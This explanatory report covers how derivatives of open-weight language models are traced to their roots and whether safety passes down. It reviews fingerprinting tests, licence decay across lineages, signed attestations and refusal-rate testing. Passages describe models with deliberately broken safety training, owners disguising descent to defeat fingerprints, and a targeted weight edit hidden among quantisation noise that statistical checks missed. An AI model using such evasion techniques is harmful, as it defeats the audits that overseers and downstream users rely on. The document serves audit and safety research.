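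This method gives exact p-values without access to the suspect model's weights, but the tester has to know the order of at least part of the training data. Few developers of open-weight models publish that order. The method can also reveal unintentional errors in a model's documentation. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that Pythia-2.8B-deduped, a model widely used in research, was trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation stated.

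The table compares the main tests on their developers' own benchmarks.

| Test | Access to the suspect model | Cases tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing of hidden units | Weights | 21 models of the Llama-7B design, forming 210 pairs | p-values near zero for all 69 related pairs |
| modelDNA | A sample of the weights | 15 published models, each compared with 8 candidate parents | Found all 13 true parents; no false matches in 107 other comparisons |
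| Parent, child and extra model | Weights | Families of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Detected 97% and 99% of related pairs; wrongly matched 2% and 1% of others |
| Shared mistakes | Answers | 56 published models, forming 770 ordered pairs | Detected 88% of related pairs while wrongly matching 1% of others |
| Order of training data | Answers, preferably with probabilities | 41 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models | p-value of about one in 100 million or less for all but six |

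These figures are not directly comparable, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as related. Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled student as independent of its teacher, while Zhang and colleagues treat the two as related. If a test finds no link between them, Zhu and colleagues would count that result as correct and Zhang and colleagues would count it as a miss.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) avoids some of these problems by running seven methods on the same models, which the researchers had trained themselves, so they knew each model's history. On very small networks, four methods that compare weights perfectly separated descendants from independent models and distilled students. On GPT-2, three of them did so again, but the fourth, which is based on singular values, became much less accurate. IPGuard, an output-based method, did better than the fourth on GPT-2 but still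 made errors. One of the three successful methods was the paper's own, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

Zhang and colleagues also retested four earlier output-only methods, which detected between 7% and 19% of related pairs at the same 1% false-match rate. Much of this failure occurred because the tester had formatted the questions differently for the root and the suspect. When both models received the questions in the same plain format, the best earlier method detected 82% of related pairs, against 90% for Stemma. Both comparisons matter because an outsider testing an app often can't control the format.

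Even at a 1% rate of false matches, an auditor who compares one suspect with 100 unrelated root models should expect about one false match. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their test as the only basis for an accusation. UPOV's approach to disputes would be sensible here. The owner of the initial variety has to raise the claim, and the second breeder may then have to produce the new variety's breeding history if there is evidence of close similarity. A model's developer could answer a claim with training logs or signed records.

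### Cisco's toolkit

Cisco, which sells security products to companies that use AI, released a free Model Provenance Kit in April 2026. It compares two models, or checks one against a database of about 150 base models.

The kit first compares the models' published designs. According to Cisco's announcement, identical design specifications are enough to classify two models as related. This is risky, because Zhu and colleagues' control models had identical designs but independent weights. In ambiguous cases, the kit then compares the weights in five ways. Two of these use the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent fragments of text inside the model. They compare how the embeddings relate to one another and how large they are, because both patterns tend to survive fine-tuning. The other three compare the normalisation layers, how the size of the weights varies from layer to layer, and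 a sample of the weights themselves.

The kit combines the five into a score from 0 to 1, with 0.70 as the threshold. It leaves out the tokenizer, which splits text into fragments, because developers often reuse existing ones. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) gives the example of StableLM and Pythia, which use the same tokenizer but share no weights.

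Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models and reports four errors. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers, or replacing a model's entire vocabulary. Some of the pairs were difficult, but Cisco built both the kit and the benchmark, and it has a commercial interest in persuading companies to check where their models come from. No independent test appears to have been published.

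The largest application so far is Cisco's study with another company, VAIL. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined Nemotron, a family of models from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia's documentation shows that it built some of them on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own base models. The researchers asked whether the Qwen-based models still looked like Qwen.

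For each Nemotron model, Cisco's kit listed the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. VAIL's method, which compares how models respond to fixed inputs, listed the 100 most similar in a catalogue of 1,159. The table shows what share of the listed models were Qwen models.

| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share, Cisco | Qwen share, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own base models | 11.9% | 20.4% |
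| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order, and randomly reshuffling the models between groups almost never produced so clear an ordering (p = 0.00001 for Cisco and 0.00002 for VAIL). But these are results about group averages. A typical Qwen-based Nemotron had about three Qwen models among its 15 nearest neighbours, when chance would give about two. Other Qwen-based Nemotron models may have taken some of the remaining places, making the link look weaker than it is. A list of neighbours still wouldn't identify a particular model's parent. Several of the Nemotron models are also variants from one series, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

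Nvidia's own base models show why weights and behaviour need separate tests. Their weights resembled Qwen's no more than chance would predict, but their responses were closer to Qwen's than expected. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference. Chang and colleagues caution that differences between the catalogues or the methods could also explain it.

### What the tests miss

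A distilled student has none of its teacher's weights, so an auditor who relies on weights can be wrong about where its behaviour came from. Nvidia built AceReason-Nemotron-7B on a DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek had made by training a Qwen model on answers from its own R1. Chang and colleagues correctly list AceReason as having Qwen weights, but comparing weights would not reveal that much of DeepSeek's contribution came from R1.

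Output tests might recover some of these links. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a method that also works for models with no weights in common, but its results only provide leads for closer analysis and do not establish descent. Shang and colleagues tried to detect distilled image classifiers by first distilling them back into the original model's design. They detected 76% of cases when the distilled classifier was 65% accurate, and 36% when it was 49% accurate. The original model was about 90% accurate, so even the better distilled classifier performed much worse than the original.

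Heavy modification also weakens the signal. Shang and colleagues' detection rates fell as they pruned more of a model, especially for language models, though heavy pruning also made the models much less useful. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' experiments, three of the fine-tunes with the weakest evidence of descent had become far worse than their parents at predicting ordinary text. A derivative that still works well is therefore more likely to be traceable, but this is not guaranteed.

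The reference databases are small, with 37 base models in modelDNA's and about 150 in Cisco's. They can still cover many models, because a database of roots can identify descendants without listing each one, and a few popular roots have a very large number of descendants. But if X, the other parent of C, came from a little-known developer, both databases would probably lack it. An auditor might then trace C to A and overlook X, even though X did more to weaken C's safety.

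Outsiders can't inspect a hosted model's weights unless the owner cooperates or a court orders access. Some owners may also disguise a model's descent. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that researchers have defeated fingerprints once thought robust, and don't claim their tool can withstand every such attempt. Zhang and colleagues assume that the suspect model's owner hasn't adapted it to avoid their test. A match is therefore much stronger evidence that two models are related than the absence of a match is that they aren't.

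### Traceable to a safe model, but unsafe

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, based a model fingerprint on refusal. They gave models harmful and harmless prompts and recorded the models' internal states. At each layer, they subtracted the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a direction associated with refusing. They then averaged these directions across the middle layers and compared the results between models, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

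The method matched all 76 tested derivatives to the correct family out of six. Quantised copies scored at least 0.97 against their roots on average, and merges between 0.67 and 0.79. Independently trained models scored below 0.1 against each other.

Xu and Sheng then tested two models with deliberately broken safety training. Both still scored about 0.5 against their roots, far above the level for unrelated models, so a fingerprint derived from refusal can identify a model's ancestor even when the model no longer refuses reliably.

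Xu and Sheng suggest that the lower score could be a sign of tampering, but it would be ambiguous. A pruned derivative of Llama-3.1-8B scored only about 0.3 against a quantised copy from the same family, lower than the models with broken safety training, and the researchers attribute this to the pruning. A high score doesn't show that a model is safe either, since Han and Takahashi's Qwen programming model kept almost the same refusal direction as its root and still became much less safe.

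In plant law, too, descent does not guarantee inherited traits. UPOV's notes do not limit how many differences derivation may cause, and they allow differences in essential characteristics. A variety can therefore be essentially derived from a rust-resistant wheat even if it has lost the resistance.

Ancestry is still useful to investigators because, if they discover a flaw in A, knowing its descendants tells them which other models to check. As Chang and colleagues point out, lineage shows a route by which a weakness could have passed down, but only a separate test can show whether it did. Good behaviour also needs a separate test, since a model descended from a safe one is not necessarily safe. A perfect audit of D's ancestry would trace it through C and B to A, and would also find X, but it would not show how often D answers harmful requests.

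## Do model cards, licences, registries and signed records carry safety information down the line?

If every maker recorded their model's ancestry, what they changed and how they tested the result, nobody would need to infer the ancestry from the weights. Uploaders already write model cards and choose licences, platforms store both, and engineers are designing signed records that reveal tampering. But A's developer can only write about A, so the makers of B, C and D would each have to pass the information on and update it for useful information to reach the health app that runs D.

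### What makers write on model cards

The model card is the obvious place for safety information, since Hugging Face displays it on the model's page. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of the models in their census, and half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words. On average, a parent's card was about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated", which probably come from fine-tuning software. Such a card may list the training settings in detail without mentioning refusals.

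Popular models have fuller documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 had some safety-specific content, but only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with a model. Among these models, the amount of safety content in a card depended on the developer and hardly at all on the number of downloads.

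The figure of 376 is less reassuring than it looks, because the safety content was often only a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content". Chae and colleagues object that such a warning leaves out what the developer tested, how the model failed and under what conditions. They also describe a "hidden heritage" problem. Developers often train a model on another model's answers or use another model to judge its answers, but they rarely disclose this in a standard way in their model cards. Users then can't tell whether the model's style of refusing came from another model.

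Documentation is less complete for ordinary derivatives. In Han and Takahashi's audit, no more than 26 of 388 cards for derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B covered the task, the training method, the dataset and safety. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) summarises earlier audits with similar results. One scored 100 cards against the EU's documentation requirements and usually found the technical details, but little about safety.

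### Licences and use restrictions

A developer who wants to impose conditions on later makers normally uses a licence. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, provided that people keep the copyright notice. Google's Gemma licence, by contrast, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. The Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) also require derivatives to keep their use restrictions.

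Uploaders can choose a different licence for a derivative even when the parent's terms forbid it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists changes that signal a problem, such as replacing a RAIL licence with one that lacks its restrictions, or putting any new licence on a derivative when the parent's licence forbids distributing modified versions.

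Applications often fail to meet even the lightest licence conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 2,104 links between properly licensed models and applications that used them, and only 121 of the applications had kept the model's copyright notice. Missing information can also be replaced with false certainty. *Don't Trust the Label* found that an unknown licence upstream became a definite one downstream in 91,067 of 232,270 chains.

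Some restrictions may never have had legal force. Chae and colleagues point out that Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but neither the model cards nor the licence terms refer to it. Most Qwen models carry the Apache licence, which grants broad rights without conditions on use. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to. Whether copyright protects model weights at all is also unsettled.

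*Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models whose licences include acceptable use policies account for a growing share of downloads, while Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive within model families. Both findings can be true if developers of popular root models add restrictions and developers of derivatives drop them.

### An audit of two million repositories

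In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how far ethical-use restrictions pass from models to their descendants. They collected data on 2,142,823 public Hugging Face repositories in October 2025 and wrote software to work out which models descended from which.

The software searched for a model's parents in its metadata, in the text and tables of its card, and in its name, since endings such as "-GGUF" indicate a quantised copy. It matched the names it found to real repositories and ignored tables of test results, where makers list other models only for comparison. This produced 1,033,781 links between parent and child models.

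As a check on the software, GPT-5 read 417 repositories and listed each model's parents. About 94% of the software's links matched GPT-5's, and the software found about 94% of the links GPT-5 had listed. When GPT-5 found no parent, the software also found none only 69% of the time, so some of the lineages probably contain false links.

A second program searched the licences for phrases such as "must not" or "prohibited" near words for harmful uses, such as weapons, surveillance or hate speech. In a test on 200 licences, it found 81 of the 89 that restricted harmful uses and wrongly flagged three of the other 111. Xu and colleagues then selected 1,916 root models with such restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps.

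### A half-life of 1.31 steps

The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell quickly with each step. An exponential curve with a half-life of 1.31 steps fitted the decline closely (R² = 0.98). After n steps, the share remaining on this curve is

R(n) = 0.5^(n/1.31)

This gives 59% after one step, 20% after three and 2% after seven, so each step keeps about 59% of what the previous one left. Visible licence restrictions are therefore lost at a nearly constant rate per step, which the experiments on refusals did not show.

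Xu and colleagues also asked whether an auditor could work out, from public evidence, which restrictions apply to a model. They sorted models into four states:

- A model is decidable if its own terms are clear and nothing upstream puts them in doubt.
- It is inconsistent if it has a permissive licence but descends from a model whose licence requires derivatives to keep its restrictions.
- It is undecidable because of missing evidence if the software can't classify its own terms.
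- It is undecidable because of ambiguity if its own terms are clear but an ancestor's are missing, or if it merges restricted and unrestricted parents and there is too little evidence to settle which terms apply.

The auditable share is the proportion of models in the decidable and inconsistent states. It changed very differently from the share of models that still showed a restriction.

| Steps from the root | Still shows a restriction (fitted curve) | Auditable |
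|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 59% | 38% |
| 2 to 4 | 35%, 20% and 12% | At times above 50% |
| 6 | 4% | 26% |
| 7 | 2% | 9% |

The difference arises mainly because a clear permissive licence counts as auditable. If A has a restrictive licence and B's maker replaces it with MIT, B no longer shows a restriction, but an auditor can still read B's terms and compare them with A's. More than half of the models at some steps can therefore be auditable even though far fewer still show a restriction.

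A model can also show a restriction without being auditable, if it repeats A's restrictions but has another ancestor with no stated licence. That may help explain why the auditable share is the lower of the two after one step. The measures also differ because the first counts every pair of a root and a descendant, while the second counts each model once.

The recovery after step one is possible because the models at step two descend only from the step-one models that somebody chose to build on. A child of a model with missing terms can't be auditable, so the share could recover only if the undocumented models at step one had fewer children, on average, than the documented ones.

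Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which the auditable share is 20% or less. They place it at step seven. This result depends on the cut-off, although they describe it as stable. With a cut-off of 30%, the horizon is step six. With 40%, it is step one, because the share has already fallen to 38% by then. The drop at the first step matters more in practice than later drops, since few downloads go to models with long lineages.

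The rules may somewhat overstate the problem. Taken literally, they treat a licence as unknown if it has no restrictions on harmful use and isn't on a list of permissive licences. The GNU General Public License (GPL), a common software licence that requires derivatives to stay open, would count as unknown even though its terms are public.

The audit tracked evidence of licence terms and did not test how any model behaves. A quantised copy can keep its parent's exact licence after losing most of its refusals, and a fine-tune with the wrong licence may still refuse as reliably as its root. The half-life of 1.31 steps therefore describes the loss of licence evidence, not how fast safety training wears off.

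### Merges and Python packages

A merged model can have parents with conflicting licences. Xu and colleagues examined 3,304 merges with at least one restricted parent. Of the merges that also had an unrestricted parent, 6.6% had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents were all restricted. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the number of parents, the gap was between two and three percentage points.

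That effect is small and may have other causes. Even the best-matched groups differed in the age of their models, so changing habits on the platform could explain some of it. Both rates are also low partly because Xu and colleagues counted merges with no stated licence as not having switched to a permissive one.

Xu and colleagues tested whether licence terms fade in every open system by studying PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, where packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form. They scored each licence from 0 for permissive to 1 for the strictest, and started from packages under the GPL. The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to step five. They conclude that the collapse among models comes from how people record and reuse models, and is not inevitable in open systems.

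The comparison gives limited support for that conclusion. The first drop is at least as steep as the one for model restrictions. The analysis also leaves out packages with no identifiable licence, although missing licences are the main problem among models. It is hard to tell how much of the plateau reflects inherited terms, because there is no score for packages without a GPL ancestor. The Python data do show that licence restrictions need not fade towards zero.

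### Three simulated remedies

Xu and colleagues simulated three rules that a platform could apply to models with missing terms. Under the first, a model takes on the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under the second, it inherits terms only if its ancestors agree. The third, mandatory declaration, also uses inheritance where possible, but assigns restrictive terms by default to a model with nothing to inherit. The table shows the average horizon when the platform applies a rule to different shares of the models with missing terms.

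| Share of models covered | Copy the strictest terms | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| All | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Requiring ancestors' terms to agree did about as well as copying the strictest terms. Both rules fail when no ancestor has any terms, which is the case for many models with missing terms.

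Partial enforcement is also weak because one model with missing terms makes every model below it ambiguous. If a lineage has three such models and the platform has a 75% chance of fixing each, it will fix all three only 42% of the time (0.75³). With a 50% chance for each, it will fix all three 12.5% of the time.

Mandatory declaration does better because it also fills gaps that inheritance can't. It begins to help at moderate enforcement, but at 50% enforcement the gain is only a step and a half on average, and many runs showed none. The default also supplies a label where there was no answer to recover, so a model whose makers never intended any restriction would get a restrictive label. This would count as a success under Xu and colleagues' measure.

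### Registries and bills of materials

Xu and colleagues also recommend that platforms keep a registry of derivations that doesn't depend on what each maker discloses. Hugging Face relies mostly on uploaders' tags. A platform could instead record the parent model when someone uses its tools to create a derivative, though it would miss derivatives made elsewhere.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a case that shows why such a registry would be useful. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. But no software linked the dataset to the models descended from it, so nobody could compile a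 full list of those models.

*Attestream* (2026) describes one way to keep such links. Each new model's entry lists its maker, a digital fingerprint of the file, the data used, the date and a reference to the previous model's entry. An investigator can follow these references back through the whole ancestry. An entry can reference only one previous model, so the format works for a fine-tune such as B but not for a merge such as C.

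Another proposal is the AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a model. It can cover the base model, datasets, software, licence, and known limitations and risks. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an existing tool to generate these lists from the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every list had the fields the format requires, but the fields for limitations, responsible use and environmental information were often sparse or missing.

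The tool may have missed information that a human reader would find in the text. But a new format can't supply facts that the maker never published. If D's page has no safety test results, a bill of materials generated from that page won't give the health app any either.

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers might also embed licence information in the weights, so that it travels with them. This looks difficult, because a 2022 study cited in *Training Leaves Traces* reviewed methods for hiding identifying marks in models and found none that reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning.

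### How a signed record works

Anyone can copy or rewrite a model card, but an attestation, which is a signed, machine-checkable statement about how a model was made, is much harder to alter without detection.

The process starts with a hash, a short number that software calculates from a file. The common method, SHA-256, always gives the same 256-bit number for the same file. If someone changes a single weight, the number changes completely, and there is no known practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify an exact copy of a model, but it can't show that B is related to A, because their hashes look nothing alike.

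The maker then uses a private key to sign a statement containing the hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Sentry* (2025) describes the format of Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software. In that format, the signed statement lists the files and their hashes, and a public log records the signature. Nobody can remove an entry from the log without detection.

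A's signature doesn't cover B, because B is a different file. B's maker has to sign a new statement that contains B's hash and the hash of its parent, A. If the makers of C and D do the same, a checker can trace D back to A, confirming each signature.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of this kind that runs from the training data to the model's individual answers. The record for a quantised model contains the hash of the full-precision original, the method and software used, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. But the record for a full-precision model has no field for a parent model, and so no obvious place to state that B came from A. The proposal is one person's draft, not an agreed standard, and the March 2026 version expired in October.

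Makers can also sign statements about how a model was trained. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that they record the versions of the data and code, the software environment, the training settings, the type of chip and a hash of the training log. Separate statements would cover the finished model, including malware scan results and a summary of evaluations. A company could then automatically accept, quarantine or block a model based on this evidence. The evaluation summary could include a refusal test, although Tan and colleagues mention only minimal checks. They have not yet reported how well the system works.

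For training data, Sharif uses a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash remains. Changing any document would change that final hash. The developer can later show that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the others. Such a proof does not show that the training run used the collection.

A log of the training run is only the maker's own account, but secure hardware can provide stronger evidence. Some processors have a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or alter, and the chip signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Erfan and colleagues list several research systems that use such hardware, including Atlas, which records a model's history, and AICert, which ties a model to its training settings and data.

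Buyers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program that ran, but they depend less on the trainer's honesty. Cesarano and Monperrus say the method isn't yet available at the scale of the largest training runs. It might be practical sooner for a fine-tune like B, which needs far less computing power.

Few of these systems have been used much in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to monitor, document and audit AI systems. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic working conditions. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that there is still no efficient way to tie signed statements about training data to the models derived from it.

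### Steps that nobody can repeat

With ordinary software, a checker can often test a signed record by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing the hashes. This doesn't work for training, because parallel chips do calculations in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding, and the differences grow over millions of small updates. If a checker reran B's fine-tuning and got different weights, that would not be evidence of cheating.

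Cesarano and Monperrus suggest rerunning the repeatable steps and relying on attestation only for training. They also argue that in-toto and SLSA, two common formats for software records, assume a single parent and a repeatable process, so they can't properly represent merging or distillation. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, are less pessimistic about the formats. They note that SLSA already has general fields for inputs and settings, but say it lacks a rule requiring makers to fill them in.

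A merge may be easier to verify than a fine-tune because it is arithmetic, with no further training. With the files for B and X, the exact recipe and the same software, a checker could probably recreate C. But if X has no recorded history, this would confirm the recipe and still leave X's origins unknown.

Liu and Tsai found that quantisation is usually harder to repeat than it looks. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF model repositories, and none recorded enough for an outsider to recreate the file exactly. The software version appeared on 19 cards, but no repository recorded the type of processor or the arithmetic settings used to make the file, and GGUF has no field for them.

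These details matter because some processors multiply and add in one operation, which rounds once, while others round after each step. The tiny difference can change the scale the software chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored values. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. They matched one using only the information on the cards, and seven once they also had the right arithmetic setting and the exact precision used for each part of the model.

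One software setting would remove most of the variation with almost no effect on text quality, but it is not the default. Until it is, even honest copies will differ, so a dishonest maker can hide changes among the differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that roughly two million small, scattered edits could pass as normal variation in a model with about 1.1 billion weights of the relevant type.

Targeted edits can have a greater effect with fewer changes. The researchers slightly altered a model's weights for one word, which made it complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks detected the edit. Sharif's limits on rounding error would have the same weakness.

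### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that whoever controlled a particular key made a statement about a file, and that neither the statement nor the file has changed since. Suppose B's maker signs a statement that B descends from A and answers 2% of harmful requests. The signature would be valid whether the maker had measured that figure, copied it from A's card or made it up. It would still be useful, because the maker could not plausibly deny having made the claim if someone later tested B and found that it answered 40%.

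A signature also can't show that the maker's own systems were secure. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how attackers broke into the build system for LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting software to AI models, and published a malicious version in early 2026. A compromised build system would still produce valid signatures, because it is the legitimate source of them.

An accurate history also doesn't establish that a model is safe. Suppose D's maker quantised C honestly, recorded every setting and signed the result, and a checker then recreated the file exactly. That would confirm that the rounding was done as described, but D could still have lost most of C's refusals in the process, as the worst of Kadadekar's copies did.

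Seed labels are more trustworthy because an official body issues them after someone has inspected the crop. A signature is equivalent to the label's seal and reference number. The signed statement would be useful to the health app as evidence about refusals only if it gave D's own hash, the test, the result and who ran it. Secure hardware could also help. Laminator, another system that Erfan and colleagues list, uses it to produce signed reports of a model's measured properties, so a buyer need not rely entirely on the seller's word that the test took place.

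## How could a derivative be tested against a safety standard?

Suppose the company behind the health app wants to test D before using it. It has to decide how many harmful requests to send and how many harmful answers D can give and still pass. Seed certifiers make the same kind of decision for every control plot, and the OECD's control-plot guidelines give a calculation for it that works for any pass-or-fail count.

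### Where the reject number comes from

The standard for basic wheat seed allows one off-type per thousand plants. A lot exactly at that limit will average four off-types per plot of 4,000 plants, but one plot may have two and the next seven. A certifier who failed every plot with five or more would reject 37% of such lots even though they meet the standard.

Suppose each of N plants has the same probability p of being an off-type, independently of the others. The number of off-types, X, then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of finding r or more is

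P(X ≥ r) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = r to k = N

C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k plants out of N. The reject number is the smallest r for which the chance of r or more off-types is at most 5% when the lot is exactly at the limit. With N = 4,000 and p = 0.001, the chance of eight or more off-types is 5.1%, just above the 5% cutoff. The chance of nine or more is 2.1%, so the lot fails at nine.

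Producer risk is the chance of failing a lot that meets the standard, and consumer risk is the chance of passing one that doesn't. The OECD's rule caps producer risk at 5% but doesn't cap consumer risk, which depends on how bad the lot is.

| True share of off-types | Average number in 4,000 plants | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the limit) | 4 | 97.9% |
| 0.2% | 8 | 59.3% |
| 0.3% | 12 | 15.5% |
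| 0.4% | 16 | 2.2% |

A lot with twice the permitted share of off-types is therefore more likely to pass than to fail. The test reliably catches only lots that are about four times over the limit.

The guidelines recommend sampling 4n plants for a standard of one off-type in n, which means 4,000 plants for one in 1,000 and 400 for one in 100. In both cases, a sample from a lot at the limit has four off-types on average, and the lot is rejected if the sample has nine or more. Smaller samples protect the buyer less. Under the one-in-1,000 standard, a sample of 1,000 plants has a reject number of four, and a lot with 0.3% off-types passes 65% of the time. With 8,000 plants the reject number is 14, and the same lot passes only 1% of the time.

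Other industries use rules that protect the buyer. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) explains that ISO 2859-2, an international standard for inspecting goods, sets sample sizes so that an unsatisfactory lot is unlikely to be accepted. A buyer's rule passes a lot only if there is good evidence that it is satisfactory, while the seed rule passes any lot without good evidence against it.

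The simplest rule for a buyer is to accept a model only if it passes every trial. A model that fails with probability p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n trials without a failure. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 trials with no failures show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 0.1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. However, requiring zero failures can reject models that meet the standard. A model that fails once in 2,000 requests has half the failure rate that a 0.1% standard allows, but only a 22% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure.

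### Testing D beside A

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety benchmark whose top grade happens to match the limit for basic seed. According to *AILuminate* (2025), a system earns that grade, "Excellent", if no more than 0.1% of its answers break the benchmark's rules. No system had earned it at the time. Model A, with a harmful compliance rate of 2%, would give about 80 harmful answers to 4,000 requests and would fail at the ninth harmful answer. Many real root models would do worse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models and classed 11% of their answers to plainly worded harmful requests as unsafe.

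A more useful test is whether D is worse than A, with A as the standard sample. If A's true rate is 2%, the formula gives a reject number of 96 for 4,000 requests. A derivative with a true rate of 2.5% would pass about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% would pass about 1% of the time.

In practice nobody knows A's true rate, so the tester should send both models the same 4,000 requests. Suppose A answers 80 of them and D answers 110, including 60 that both answer. Then only A answers 20 requests and only D answers 50, so the models disagree on 70. If they were equally safe, each of those 70 would be equally likely to be answered by A or by D, and the chance that D answered 50 or more would be less than one in 1,000. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and giving both models the same ones removes much of that variation from the comparison.

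A statistical test of this kind can show that D is worse than A, but not whether the difference matters. With enough requests, the test would detect even a trivial difference, so a certifier needs to decide in advance how much worse a derivative may be. *AILuminate*, for example, sets its lower grades by comparing a system's rate with that of a reference system. A system with less than 1.5 times the reference rate is at least "Good", one at 1.5 to 3 times is "Fair", and anything higher is "Poor". If A were the reference, D would be at least Good below 3%, Fair from 3% to 6% and Poor above 6%. But the benchmark's reference comes from the best small open models, so its grades don't measure how far a derivative has moved from its own root.

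### What counts as a failure

The easiest method is to search answers for stock phrases. In one of their measures, Wang, Hu and colleagues count any answer containing a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and every other answer as a failure. An answer that opened with "I'm sorry you're going through this" and then listed lethal doses would count as a refusal.

Maple and colleagues use a more careful definition. They give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it helps someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either scale is a failure. An answer that condemns poisoning but gives a workable method would fail. General background that neither endorses the act nor helps much with it would pass.

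Someone then has to apply the definition to 8,000 answers, 4,000 from each model. Human reviewers are slow, and they don't always agree. When nine reviewers scored the same 40 answers for Maple and colleagues, their reliability was 0.88 on the final verdict, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two component scores. Most testers therefore use another language model as the judge.

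Maple and colleagues' automated judges passed 16% of the answers that humans had called harmful and flagged 38% of those that humans had called acceptable. The 38% figure comes from answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These answers are often strangely formatted and hard to judge. The figure can't hold for all answers, because the same judges flagged only 11% of answers to plain requests.

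Even small judging errors matter when failures are rare. Suppose A and D both have a true failure rate of 2%, and the judge misses 16% of harmful answers. If it also wrongly flags 1% of A's acceptable answers, it will count about 106 failures for A. If fine-tuning made D chattier and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its acceptable answers, it will count about 145 for D. D would look much less safe than A even though their true rates are the same. Testing the models together cancels only the errors that affect both equally.

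*Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model's true failure rate exceeds a chosen limit. The test's cut-off allows for the judge's mistakes, with the aim of limiting the chance of certifying an unreliable model. The certifier would still need enough human verdicts on D's own answers to know how often the judge is wrong about them.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

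The judge's instructions can also change the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge the same set of answers, which six models had given to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording, while GPT-4.1's share stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%.

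If one laboratory tested A and another tested D with different instructions, the gap between their results might come entirely from the instructions. But in Zhang's results, the sensitivity was concentrated in copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test and swung by almost 40 percentage points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. Most model rankings also stayed the same after the rewording, and the reversals were mainly among models with similar rates. A test that left out copyright would probably be much steadier.

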